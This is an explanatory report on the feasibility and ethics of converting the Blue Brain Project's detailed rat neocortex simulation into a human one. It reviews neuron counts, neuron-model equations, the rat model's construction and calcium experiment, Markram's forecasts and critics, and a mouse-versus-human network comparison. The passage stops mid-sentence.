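# Turning a Detailed Rodent Cortex Simulation into a Human One: Feasibility and Ethics

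## The neocortex, and how much detail a computer model of it keeps

The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Perception and planning depend on it, as does language in humans. Neuroscientists have built detailed computer models of rodent neocortex that include the branching shape of each nerve cell and the pores that carry its electric currents. Some people expect that such a model, once it works, will be only a few parameter changes away from a model of human neocortex. Whether they are right depends largely on what counts as a parameter, and judging that requires some knowledge of anatomy and of what goes into a model neuron.

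### Cells, layers and columns

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body, a tree of branches (the dendrites) that receives signals, and a long fibre (the axon) that passes them on. The concentrations of ions (charged atoms) differ between the inside and outside of the cell, which creates a voltage across its membrane called the membrane potential. Ions cross the membrane through ion channels, proteins that open and close, many in response to the voltage. When input raises the voltage enough, sodium channels open in a chain reaction and the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond. The spike travels down the axon to synapses, junctions where the neuron releases a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and neuroscientists think learning and memory depend on these changes.

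Neurons in the neocortex lie in layers, usually six, between the surface of the brain and the white matter, the mass of axons underneath. Pyramidal cells, named for the shape of their cell bodies, are the main excitatory neurons, meaning that they make the cells they contact more likely to fire. Interneurons connect locally and are mostly inhibitory. In the mouse, inhibitory interneurons make up 15 to 20% of cortical neurons, according to the literature review *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain*. The neocortex makes up 20 to 48% of the brain in small mammals such as mice and shrews, and 75 to 84% in humans, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024).

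Neuroscientists also speak of the cortical column, a small vertical cylinder that runs through all the layers. The evidence goes against the view, once held by many of them, that the column is a repeating unit and a large cortex is just a small one with more columns, which would make scaling up look easy. Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013), in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, found that the number of neurons beneath a patch of surface of a given size varies 4.5-fold across areas of mouse cortex. A recent cell count, *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, uses "column" only for a piece of tissue "of arbitrary width" between the surface and the white matter.

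### How many neurons

A mouse has about 10 million cortical neurons, though counts vary, partly because researchers define the cortex differently. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 5.05 million in each hemisphere, excluding the hippocampus and amygdala, while an earlier count that included the hippocampus came to 13.7 million. Many anatomists also exclude the piriform area (which handles smell) and the entorhinal area (next to the hippocampus) from the neocortex. Without these areas, the total from Herculano-Houzel and colleagues is 8.6 million. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives the same figure for the neocortex. The rat, the animal behind some of the most detailed models, has about 20 million neocortical neurons, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius,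 2014).

The usual figure for humans is 16 billion neurons, based on four brains. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) compares it with three larger studies, which averaged 10.2 billion (43 brains), 16.5 billion (111 brains) and 21 billion (94 brains). Counts for individual people ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion. The studies used two counting methods. Stereology samples cells in tissue sections and extrapolates, while the isotropic fractionator breaks the tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample of those. The difference in method can't explain the whole gap, because the fractionator produced both the 10.2 billion average and the 16.3 billion usually rounded to 16.

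The same four brains gave the total of 86 billion neurons for the whole human brain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a second study, of five women, points to between 61 and 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the 86 billion figure. The estimate of 16 billion neurons for the cortex has the same sample-size problem and is best read as between 10 and 21 billion. On those averages, a human cortex has between 1,000 and 2,000 times as many neurons as a mouse cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the human neocortex has 164 trillion synapses, plus or minus 17%, or about ten thousand per neuron.

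### From point neurons to branching ones

The cheapest way to model a neuron is to leave out its shape. A point-neuron model gives the whole cell a single voltage and one or a few equations. The commonest version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, side by side with a resistor, which lets charge leak away. Any current that enters the cell must go into one or the other. Adding up the two currents and rearranging gives

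$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here *u* is the membrane potential and *u*<sub>rest</sub> is its value with no input. *I(t)* is the input current at time *t*, and *R* is the membrane's resistance. The time constant *τ* equals *R* times the capacitance, and it sets how quickly the effect of an input fades. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest (the leak), and the second pushes it away.

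This equation does not produce spikes, so the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* adds a firing threshold. When *u* reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and returns *u* to a reset value. Under a steady input the voltage would settle at *u*<sub>rest</sub> + *RI* if there were no reset, so the model cell fires only if that level is above the threshold. The model leaves out the membrane changes that drive a real spike, as *A review of the integrate-and-fire neuron model* notes.

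Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley put those changes into equations in 1952, working from recordings of the giant axon of the squid. A modern detailed model cuts the neuron into compartments, short pieces of dendrite, cell body or axon, and gives each one an equation of the Hodgkin-Huxley type. For compartment *j*, in the simplest version, it reads

$$C_j \frac{dV_j}{dt} = -\bar g_{\text{Na}} m^3 h\,(V_j - E_{\text{Na}}) - \bar g_{\text{K}} n^4 (V_j - E_{\text{K}}) - g_{\text{L}}(V_j - E_{\text{L}}) + \sum_k g_{jk}(V_k - V_j) + I_j$$

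The left side is the current that charges the compartment's membrane, which equals its capacitance *C<sub>j</sub>* times the rate at which its voltage *V<sub>j</sub>* changes. The first three terms on the right are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each is a conductance (how easily the ions pass) times the difference between the compartment's voltage and *E*, the voltage at which that current stops. The barred conductances *ḡ* are the values with every channel open. The gate variables *m*, *h* and *n* run from 0 to 1, and *m*³*h* is the fraction of sodium channels open and *n*⁴ the fraction of potassium channels. The sum is the total current flowing in along the branch from neighbouring compartments, where *g<sub>jk</sub>* is the conductance joining compartment *j* to its neighbour *k*. *I<sub>j</sub>* is the current from synapses or an experimenter's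 electrode.

Each gate has an equation of its own. For *m* it is

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \alpha_m(V_j)\,(1-m) - \beta_m(V_j)\,m$$

where *α<sub>m</sub>* and *β<sub>m</sub>* are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close, and both depend on the voltage. This is where the spike comes from. A rising voltage opens the *m* gates, sodium rushes in, and the voltage rises further, until the slower *h* gates shut off the sodium and the *n* gates let potassium out. No one has to write in a threshold by hand.

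More detailed neuron models take more computing time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an integrate-and-fire neuron needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond and a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron from a few hundred to well over a thousand, with each extra compartment adding more. Some models use thousands of compartments per cell, though two to five may be enough for many purposes. Models with several compartments can show effects that a point neuron cannot, such as spikes that start and stay within one dendrite. Simulations that follow individual atoms are more detailed still, but they cover a few microseconds at best, and Zanichelli and colleagues think simulating even one whole neuron this way is infeasible.

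A low-abstraction model keeps the branch shapes and ion channels of every neuron, so converting one from rodent to human requires human measurements for every branch and channel type. For example, humans have longer dendrites than mice. A point-neuron model can't represent this difference because its neurons have no branches, so making it human can involve little more than enlarging the network and adjusting a few constants.

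### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, distinguish simulation from emulation, though people often use the words interchangeably. A simulation matches the target system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but does not necessarily reproduce the internal causes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

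The phrase "at a chosen level" matters because a model might reproduce the causes at the level of spikes but miss them at the level of molecules. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) sets a working minimum for a biologically faithful emulation. It includes a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, multi-compartment cells, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body. No existing brain model meets this minimum. Detailed rodent models represent the cells well but the wiring badly, because the largest piece of rodent brain imaged finely enough to trace the connections is about a cubic millimetre, so modellers have to assume most of them. When it isn't being contrasted with "emulation", "simulation" is the ordinary word for any running model of brain tissue, detailed or not.

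### What "a few parameter changes" could mean

The strong form of the claim is that changing a few parameters in a working low-abstraction model of rodent neocortex would produce a working model of human neocortex. This expectation is held mainly by people in and around the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to build a digital rodent brain that began in 2005.

The idea that changing a few parameters could turn a rodent cortex simulation into a human one has some support. Mahon found the types of cortical neuron, their electrical properties and their basic circuits remarkably consistent across marsupial and placental mammals. Much of the increase in humans is in quantities such as the number of neurons and the length of their dendrites, so one could see the human cortex as having more of the same parts. But Schons estimates that one digital neuron with its synapses usually needs thousands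 of parameters, which means at least ten billion for a mouse cortex. Changing only a few of these would have almost no effect, so the claim must be about a special kind of parameter. The word "parameter" has at least three meanings in this debate.

A model setting is a single number that the modeller can change without collecting new data. Neuron density is one example, and changing it takes seconds. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain* gives an average of about 92,600 neurons per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, while Walløe and colleagues report roughly 36,000 to 37,000 for the human frontal lobe.

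It can also mean species data, the measured cell shapes, electrical properties and connection statistics used to build a model of one species. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) describes an atlas that sorts the cells of the mouse brain into 5,274 clusters by gene activity, using some 3.8 million cells from 53 brain slices, and links these clusters to 458 types defined by shape and electrical behaviour. The link depends on about a thousand cortical neurons in which experimenters had recorded gene activity, electrical behaviour and shape together. A human version needs human neurons, and living ones come mostly from tissue that surgeons remove during operations. Even with good recordings, a model cell that fires like the real one may have the wrong channel densities, because quite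 different sets of densities can produce the same firing.

A brain also has an individual state, the particular wiring and synaptic strengths it has acquired through growth and learning, such as the synapses that hold one mouse's memory of a bad experience. Even genetically identical mice have lasting differences in how anxious or sociable they are, so no amount of data about the species can determine the state of one animal's brain. Very little of this has been mapped in humans. The largest piece of human cortex mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre and contains roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them.

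If "parameter" means a model setting, parameters are easy to change, but changing them turns a mouse model into a human one only if the mouse's species data also apply to humans. The main dispute is whether those data do apply. Individual state matters most for copying a particular person. A model of a generic patch of human cortex could perhaps use statistically plausible wiring, although a network whose synapses have never learned anything may not count as a *working* human cortex.

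If the strong claim is true, any group with a good rodent model could soon simulate human brain tissue, and would need to know beforehand whether the simulated tissue has moral status, meaning interests that count for their own sake. If the claim is false, simulating human tissue would first require years of slow and fairly visible data collection, which would leave time to work out rules.

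## Blue Brain's rat cortex and the expectation that human cortex would follow

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss technical university EPFL, launched the Blue Brain Project in July 2005 as a joint venture with IBM. Its first goal was to model one column of rat neocortex. Ten years later, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) presented the full result, a simulated block of 0.29 cubic millimetres with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. How easily such a model could be turned into a human one depends on the data and methods used to build it.

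### Building a block of rat cortex

The tissue came from the part of the cortex that handles touch in the hind limbs of two-week-old rats. Markram's group cut it into slices 0.3 millimetres thick, recorded from more than 14,000 neurons with fine glass pipettes and stained them. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to sort them by shape, and the group traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. They ended up with 55 shape types. They had no tracings for three rare types, so they used cells of the same kind from a neighbouring layer. Slicing cuts off branches, so one program regrew the missing ends. Another made extra copies of each cell with slightly different branch angles and lengths, to give the model something like the variety of real tissue.

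Next the group needed a block to put the cells in. Published neuron densities ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too low to account for the number of synapses, so the group did its own count and got about 108,700. The block's height is the thickness of the cortex, about 2.1 millimetres. The hind-limb area has no visible columns to set the width, so the group put traced neurons into wider and wider cylinders until the dendrites in the middle had almost stopped getting denser, at a radius of 0.21 millimetres. Later papers call the block a column, though its edges don't correspond to any boundary in the tissue.

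A program then gave each cell a random position within its layer. It picked the cell's shape from the 8% that fitted that position best, meaning their branches reached the layers where such branches usually end.

With the cells in place, the program looked for touches, the points where an axon passes close enough to another cell to form a synapse. It found about 638 million. Most of these can't be real synapses, because counting them all would connect nearly every cell to its neighbours. The program therefore pruned them in three rounds:

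1. It removed some touches at random.
2. It dropped pairs of cells with too few touches between them, because real connected pairs usually share several synapses.
3. It removed more connections at random until the share of connected pairs and the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements from real tissue.

About 37 million touches (6%) remained, forming 8 million connections between cells. This calculation took the project's first supercomputer two weeks, according to the Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*, and later machines a few seconds.

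The wiring step is the main reason the method looks portable to other species. The algorithm derives connections from the cells' shapes and positions plus a handful of rules, so nobody has to trace real ones. If the same rules hold in all mammals, a modeller could put in human cells and get plausible human wiring. Markram and colleagues did not assume this, and wrote that if the algorithm gave wrong results for another species, this would point to differences in the rules.

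Each cell also needs ion channels. The group applied a standard set of electrical stimuli to more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 firing patterns. Combined with the 55 shapes, these gave 207 cell types. A search program then adjusted the densities of 13 kinds of ion channel (the barred conductances in the Hodgkin-Huxley equation) until a model cell reproduced features such as the height, width and frequency of the recorded spikes. The group copied the densities to other cells of the same type, tested them with stimuli not used for the fitting, and kept the roughly 40% that behaved realistically. Among inhibitory cells, a set of densities still worked about 60% of the time when copied to a cell with a quite different shape. That is mildly encouraging for reusing channel data, though all the cells came from young rats.

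No one had measured synaptic strength for most of the 1,941 kinds of connection in the model, so the group filled the gaps with averages for broad classes, such as all synapses from excitatory cells onto inhibitory ones. The published values made the model's synapses too weak, so the group raised them about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones, until the responses matched recordings. They argued that the original experiments had underestimated the strengths, and some other studies support this. But the paper's claim that the model reproduces experiments "without parameter tuning" can only refer to the behaviour of the whole network, because the group had already fitted the parts extensively.

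Two limits of the finished block matter for a human version. First, it is cut off from most of its inputs. The model implies 184 million synapses on the block's cells, close to the group's separate electron microscope estimate of 182 million, but only a fifth of them come from other cells in the block, and the rest come from fibres that originate elsewhere in the brain. Second, the wiring is not a copy of any actual rat's. The group generated 42 versions of the block, using measurements from five animals and their average, and each version is one plausible draw from the statistics. The model therefore contains a great deal of what this report earlier called species data, but no individual state.

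### The calcium experiment

The best test of the model involved calcium. Synapses release neurotransmitter more readily when the fluid around them contains more calcium, and some types are more sensitive to it than others. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with 2 millimoles of calcium per litre, about twice the level in a living brain (0.9 to 1.1).

Markram and colleagues built a larger virtual slice from seven blocks, with 139,834 neurons, and ran it at two calcium levels. At 2 millimoles per litre, the whole slice fired in slow bursts, about one per second, as real slices do. At 1 millimole, the bursts disappeared and the cells fired irregularly and out of step. The group then repeated the test on real slices lying on a grid of 60 electrodes and saw the same switch. In the model, the switch occurs because lower calcium weakens excitatory synapses much more than inhibitory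 ones. Lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimoles shifts the balance towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5.

This is decent evidence that the model captures something real about cortical tissue, because the simulation came first and the slice experiments agreed with it. Across the versions based on different animals, the switch happened at calcium concentrations between 1.23 and 1.31 millimolar, so a tiny change near that level flips the network from one kind of activity to another. Calcium concentration is a model setting, but it has this effect only because the model already contains measured calcium sensitivities for different kinds of synapse. Changing it also produces only a different state of rat cortex, so the result gives limited support to the "few parameters" idea.

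The group then compared the model with experiments on living animals without adjusting its parameters, an approach they called "zero tweak". To imitate the flick of a whisker, they activated 60 fibres from the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays sensory signals to the cortex. Most of the model's cells that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally fired first, as in real rats. Fewer cells reduced their firing in response than in the real animals. The model also reproduced a recent finding that some neurons ("choristers") fire in step with the cells around them while others ("soloists") fire independently, though it had somewhat too many choristers.

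"Zero tweak" needs a small qualification. The group did not adjust the model to fit each experiment, but they did choose the calcium level. They ran all of these comparisons close to the level at which the network switches, and the lifelike patterns they examined appeared only there. With much less calcium, for example, a precise pattern of timing among groups of three cells disappeared.

The model has no blood vessels or glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. It also lacks gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and the chemical signals that alter the state of the whole cortex, as happens between sleep and waking. Its synapses do not change with experience, so it cannot learn, which is perhaps the most important omission for a "working" cortex. It represents only one cortical area in two-week-old males of one rat strain.

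### The enlarged model

The project's last big cortical model appeared in two preprints, one in 2022 and one in 2023, and the final versions were published in January 2026. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes its structure, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes its activity. The model covers eight neighbouring regions of the rat's touch cortex and has 4.2 million neurons, about 140 times as many as the 2015 block. The neurons share 9.1 billion local synapses and 4.1 billion longer-range ones, and fibres from the thalamus add about another billion. A human neocortex has between 2,400 and 5,000 times as many neurons as this model.

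Reimann and colleagues built the larger model from a three-dimensional atlas of the rat cortex rather than by copying the small block 140 times, and they fitted cells to the local thickness and curvature. Thickness and curvature had surprisingly large effects on how much each layer contributes to a cell's connections, which casts some doubt on the idea that a big cortex is a small one repeated. The pool of traced cell shapes had hardly grown, with 1,017 cells, only 58 of them newly traced from neurons stained in living animals. The others came from slices, which do not show the details of axons beyond about a millimetre.

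Where measurements were missing, the modellers also had to borrow data, using mouse data for the rat, adult data for the young animal and data from one cortical region for another. This shows that the team was willing to carry data across species when it had to, and could be seen as a small trial run for a human model. However, rats and mice are both rodents, and the borrowing doesn't show that the substituted data would have matched the missing measurements.

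The wiring rules needed correcting even for rodents. When Reimann and colleagues compared the model's connections with a map made by electron microscope, they found that the touch-and-prune method correctly predicted which parts of other cells one major class of interneuron connects to. It failed for two other classes, which are more selective about their targets than the position of their branches would suggest. Isbister and colleagues built a second version of the wiring that added rules for this selectivity. There, inhibitory cells received more inhibition and needed more outside input to fire at realistic rates. Researchers now use both versions. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG*, a study of how brain waves arise, used the original and the rewired circuit in a piece of the model with about 210,000 neurons.

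The new model matched experiments better than the 2015 model did. Isbister and colleagues report that it reproduced the firing rates in each layer and the timing of responses to a simple stimulus to within milliseconds, and that its overall activity was more realistic. They recreated five published studies of rodent cortex with a single set of parameters, although they had used two of the five to calibrate the model.

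Isbister and colleagues report that lifelike activity in the model depends on only ten "free parameters", a term that could easily mislead. These parameters control input that substitutes for signals from the rest of the brain. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* explains that the model's neurons lack most of their synapses, because the cells that would form them lie outside the modelled regions. The modellers therefore inject random current-like noise into every cell body. Nine of the parameters set the strength of this noise for nine groups of cells, sorted by layer and by whether they are excitatory or inhibitory, and the tenth controls the structure of the noise.

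A few parameters tune the rat model once the traced cell shapes, channel densities, synapse strengths and connection rules are in place, and nearly all of these come from rodents. Once Isbister and colleagues have set a value at one level, such as the strength of a synapse in recordings from pairs of cells, they never change it later to correct the network's behavior. A human version that kept to this rule would have to start again with human cells.

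### What Markram and the project said about humans

Markram's public forecasts were much bolder than his papers. Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*, reported from Lausanne that the project had simulated a column of about 10,000 neurons in less than two years. "Now we just have to scale it up," Markram told him. Markram believed that computers were holding the team back. He estimated that simulating the human brain would involve about 500 petabytes of data, and that on existing chips the electricity would cost $3 billion a year. He expected to model a complete rat brain within two years and, if computers kept improving at the same pace, a complete human brain on a single machine within ten.

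Markram repeated the ten-year forecast for the human brain in a 2009 TED talk, according to *How Blue is the Sky?*, Frégnac's (2021) critical history of the project. By 2011 he was describing the work differently, telling the journal *Science* that his team was building a facility for making brain models and that the end result would be more boring than the public hoped. Frégnac adds that the project's official end point later moved to 2050.

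The rat forecast is the fairer test because it did not depend on new human data. Seven years after the interview with Lehrer, the project published a model of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Fourteen years after the interview, it had modelled about a fifth as many neurons as the rat's neocortex contains. Limited computing power caused part of the delay, as Markram had predicted. But the group also spent those years on work that more computing power could not have replaced, which included recounting neurons, correcting synapse strengths and revising the wiring.

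In October 2015 Markram still presented simulating the human brain mainly as a computing problem. He said that a human simulation would need a billion times more calculation than the rat block, according to Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*. The human brain has only about three million times as many neurons as the block, so he was either allowing for far more detail in each cell or speaking loosely.

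The project makes a different, more defensible claim in its more considered statements. In *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, Fan and Markram (2019) argue that neuroscientists will never measure the whole brain and should look for principles that predict the missing parts. They ask how little data would be enough to rebuild a brain. In its FAQ, the Blue Brain Project extends this idea to other species, arguing that once researchers have solved the general problem of rebuilding a brain from very sparse data, they can apply the process "to any brain". It also describes work on rodents, which are mammals, as a closer step to the "adjustments needed to simulate the human brain".

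The FAQ's phrase "adjustments needed" is the closest wording in these sources to "a few parameter changes", but the FAQ doesn't say how many adjustments or call them small. More importantly, it predicts that the process, rather than the model itself, will carry over from rodents to humans. That process takes measurements as its input, so a human model would still need human measurements. Markram comes closer to the strong claim in Lehrer's interview, where "just" scaling up suggests that the column itself would do for a human brain, but he doesn't mention parameters there either.

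By the end, the Blue Brain Project was also claiming an "initial draft of a part of the human brain", which *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* lists among the project's achievements. The only work listed there with humans in its title is a study comparing mouse and human cortical networks.

### The case for a shared plan

The expectation that the step to humans would be easy had a scientific basis. In the 1950s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the touch cortex processes information in vertical columns, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later adopted the idea for the visual cortex. If all mammals share the same column, then someone who has modelled it well in a rat has done most of the work of modelling it in a human. Lehrer described the column as a unit whose structure stays the same "from mice to men".

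Anatomists have found repeating units in the cortex of many animals. Mahon mentions bands of connections in the auditory cortex of cats, patches in the auditory cortex of echidnas, and separate zones in the platypus for touch alone and for touch combined with electrical sensing. The clearest example is in rodents, whose touch cortex contains a small cluster of cells, called a barrel, for each whisker. Columns are most common in sensory areas, but researchers have also reported them in motor areas and in areas that combine information from several sources.

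The 2015 model provided a second argument. Its data came from one cortical area of young rats, yet it reproduced findings from other areas and from adult animals, some of other species. This surprised Markram and colleagues, who suggested that the findings reflect fundamental properties of the neocortex. Javier DeFelipe, one of the 2015 paper's senior authors, wondered in *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”* what one can learn from a simulated circuit that mixes data from different brain regions. Such mixing would do little harm if circuits share fundamental properties across species.

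### Objections to the shared plan

Columns vary a great deal, even within one animal, which weakens the column argument. *Cell Type-Specific Structural Organization of the Six Layers in Rat Barrel Cortex* reports that the columns for whiskers at the bottom of a rat's snout have more than three times the volume of those for whiskers at the top. Their layers also sit at different depths, and proportional scaling does not fully account for these differences. Copying a model of one whisker's column would therefore give the wrong structure even for neighbouring whiskers. Other parts of the cortex, including the hind-limb area that Blue Brain modelled, have no visible columns to copy.

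It is also unclear what columns do. *Excitatory neuronal connectivity in the barrel cortex* cites reviewers who called the column "a structure without function", though others still defend it. A defender of the shared plan could give up columns and rely on shared cell types and wiring rules instead, roughly as the project did when it built the enlarged model from an atlas. That version is much more plausible, but it still depends on whether rodent data apply to humans, which only human data can settle.

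The argument from the model's success with other species has a different weakness. Frégnac points out that spontaneous waves and sparse firing, which Blue Brain took as encouraging signs, also appear in large models with much less biological detail. Producing them therefore does not show that a detailed model's details are right, let alone that they would be right for humans. Quite different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can also produce the same pattern of spikes, so matching the spikes does not identify their causes. Frégnac also reports that the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice thought many of the 2015 paper's fine details were probably irrelevant to some of its main predictions. They noted that some of the values that control how excitable the network is came from much simpler models of how synapses release neurotransmitters.

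This criticism applies less to the calcium result, because the group checked the model's prediction in real tissue. But it still complicates using the rat model as a starting point for a human one. If the details don't affect the model's behaviour, simpler models would do and there is little reason to convert this one, but if they do, the human details have to be right.

Other critics complained that the model performs none of a brain's functions. Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo, told Scientific American that it fell far short of explaining biological function and that its complexity far exceeded what it captured. Eliasmith had a rival approach to promote, since his group had published Spaun, a brain model with 2.5 million much simpler neurons, in 2012. But his complaint is hard to dismiss, because the closest the 2015 model comes to performing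 a task is distinguishing two inputs that arrive at slightly different places. Many of its large pyramidal cells could do this when the inputs were 0.15 millimetres apart, and a few could at 0.05 millimetres. This has some relevance to brain function, since touch cortex helps distinguish places on the skin, but the model has no body, no behaviour and nothing to learn from.

This already puts the first half of the strong claim in doubt, because it assumes a *working* model of rodent neocortex that someone could then convert. Blue Brain's models work in the sense that their activity resembles that of rat tissue under certain conditions. Nobody has shown that they can do what a rat does with its cortex. Converting one to human data would at best produce simulated human tissue with lifelike activity, which is far less than tissue that perceives or plans. Whether such activity would be enough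 to raise ethical problems is a separate question.

### Why the project started with rodents

*Scientific American* introduced Blue Brain in 2015 as a project that aims to simulate the human brain, and Markram's forecasts had encouraged that belief. But according to the Blue Brain Project FAQ, which dates from 2022 or later, the project was funded to model the mouse brain as a foundation for some future human project, and no project to simulate the human brain was under way anywhere. The Human Brain Project, a much larger European effort that Markram also conceived, had started with that aim but stopped focusing on it in 2016. The FAQ estimates that a well-funded international collaboration could produce a rough first draft of a human brain about ten years after starting, and that adding every detail would take many more.

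According to Blue Brain's FAQ, the project began with rodents mainly because far more data exist for them and no computer is yet powerful enough for a detailed human simulation. The FAQ adds that simpler animals would have been easier still, but that lessons from their brains might not carry over to mammals. None of these reasons concerns ethics. A separate answer discusses whether a digital human brain could be conscious, but does not treat the possibility as a reason to hold back. If the project's account is right, a shortage of data and computing power kept it from simulating human cortex, and neither shortage has to be permanent.

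## Mouse and human cortex compared, as networks and cell by cell

Near the end of the Blue Brain Project, some of its members tried the step from rodent to human on a small scale. In *Of mice and men*, Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a network of mouse neurons and a network of human neurons by the same method and compared the wiring. Markram helped supervise the work, and the project funded it. The group also tried enlarging mouse neurons to human size, the shortcut that the strong claim relies on, so the study is the closest thing to a direct test of that claim.

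### Two networks, one method

Kanari and colleagues modelled layers 2 and 3 of the temporal cortex, on the side of the brain. These layers take up a disproportionate share of human cortex. The group had more than 500 traced human neurons from at least 115 patients, about half as many as went into Blue Brain's 2015 rat block. Much of the tissue was healthy cortex that surgeons had removed to reach diseased tissue underneath, and some came from autopsies. *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types*, a review of work on surgical tissue, reports that the shapes of neurons from epilepsy patients were unrelated to the cause, severity or duration of the disease, which makes it less likely that illness had deformed the cells.

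The main averages were as follows.

| Layers 2 and 3, temporal cortex | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per cubic millimetre | 137,600 | 25,700 |
| Interneurons, as a share of neurons | 12% | 30% |
| Thickness of the two layers | 0.235 mm | 1.07 mm |
| Distance between neighbouring pyramidal cells | 11.5 µm | 21.3 µm |
| Total dendrite per pyramidal cell | 5.5 mm | 11.6 mm |
| Farthest reach of a pyramidal cell's dendrites | 0.35 mm | 0.69 mm |
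| Branches at the top of the cell (apical) | 36 | 54 |
| Branches at the base of the cell (basal) | 46 | 61 |

Neuron density differs more than fivefold between mouse and human in the area and layers compared here, but only about 2.5-fold between the broader averages for mouse cortex and human frontal lobe. Even a setting as simple as density therefore has to come from data on the particular area and layers being modeled.

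To build each network, a program scattered neurons evenly through a hexagonal block with sides of 476 micrometres, as tall as the two layers in that species. The human block held 10,621 pyramidal cells and 4,503 interneurons, and the mouse block held 14,377 and 2,724. The group had far fewer traced cells, so the program filled the blocks with slightly altered copies of them. Because most of the human cells had lost part of their axons, the group attached the best axons it had to intact dendrites. The program then recorded a touch wherever an axon came within 2 micrometres of another cell's dendrite.

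Up to this point the procedure is close to Blue Brain's usual one. The 2015 model went on to prune its touches until they matched measured connection rates, but human data are too thin for that. Kanari and colleagues instead deleted connections at random until about 4% of all possible connections remained in each network. They based the 4% on estimates that a human pyramidal cell receives about 15,000 synapses, four from each connected partner, and a mouse cell about 12,000, or 3.2 from each partner:

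$$\frac{15{,}000}{4} = \frac{12{,}000}{3.2} = 3{,}750$$

In a network of 100,000 cells, 3,750 partners is 3.75%. The network size is an assumption, so the 4% is a plausible round number and not a measurement. The group did not give the cells ion channels or run the networks, so the comparison covers only anatomy.

### Larger groups from sparser cells

Kanari and colleagues compared the networks by counting directed simplices, groups of neurons that all connect to one another in a consistent order. If cell A connects to B and C, and B connects to C, they form a simplex of dimension 2 (the dimension is one less than the number of cells). Each simplex has a first and a last cell, so it can pass activity in a definite direction.

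Among pyramidal cells, the human network had about three times as many simplices as the mouse network, and they reached dimension 12, compared with 9 in the mouse. This surprised the researchers because the average human pyramidal cell received connections from fewer other pyramidal cells (538) than the average mouse cell did (712). A simplex of dimension 12 has 13 cells, and all 78 pairs of them must be connected. If connections this sparse were random, neither network would contain simplices nearly as large as its largest ones, so the shapes and positions of the cells must produce them. Random networks with the same numbers of cells and connections did not reproduce the difference between the species. Interneurons followed the same pattern, with simplices up to dimension 8 in the human network and 6 in the mouse.

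Kanari and colleagues could not run a statistical test on the simplex counts because they had only one value for each dimension. Their analysis of shapes used 235 human pyramidal cells but only 38 from mice. If the networks drew on the same pools of cells, some of the human network's complexity may come from its more varied sample. The missing pieces of human axon would have the opposite effect, because longer axons would have created more touches. The group also suggests that larger simplices give human cortex more computing power. This is a reasonable guess, but the networks can't confirm it because they never fire.

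### Enlarged mouse neurons

A human pyramidal cell has about twice as much dendrite as a mouse cell and reaches about twice as far. In several ways, Kanari and colleagues checked whether a mouse cell scaled to double size would be a fair substitute for a human one.

They first reduced each neuron to a list of its branches, recording the distances from the cell body at which each branch *i* starts, *b<sub>i</sub>*, and ends, *t<sub>i</sub>*. Enlarging a neuron by a factor *α* multiplies every distance in the list by *α*. They searched for the *α* that would bring the mouse lists closest to the human ones, then tried separate factors for the starting and ending distances. Neither version fitted the human lists. Human dendrites have more branches that start close to the cell body and then run a long way, and the difference is greatest between 200 and 500 micrometres from the cell body. The same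 pattern appeared in layer 5 and in the hippocampus.

The group's measure of a neuron's complexity shows why uniform enlargement can't work. It is the entropy of the branch lengths,

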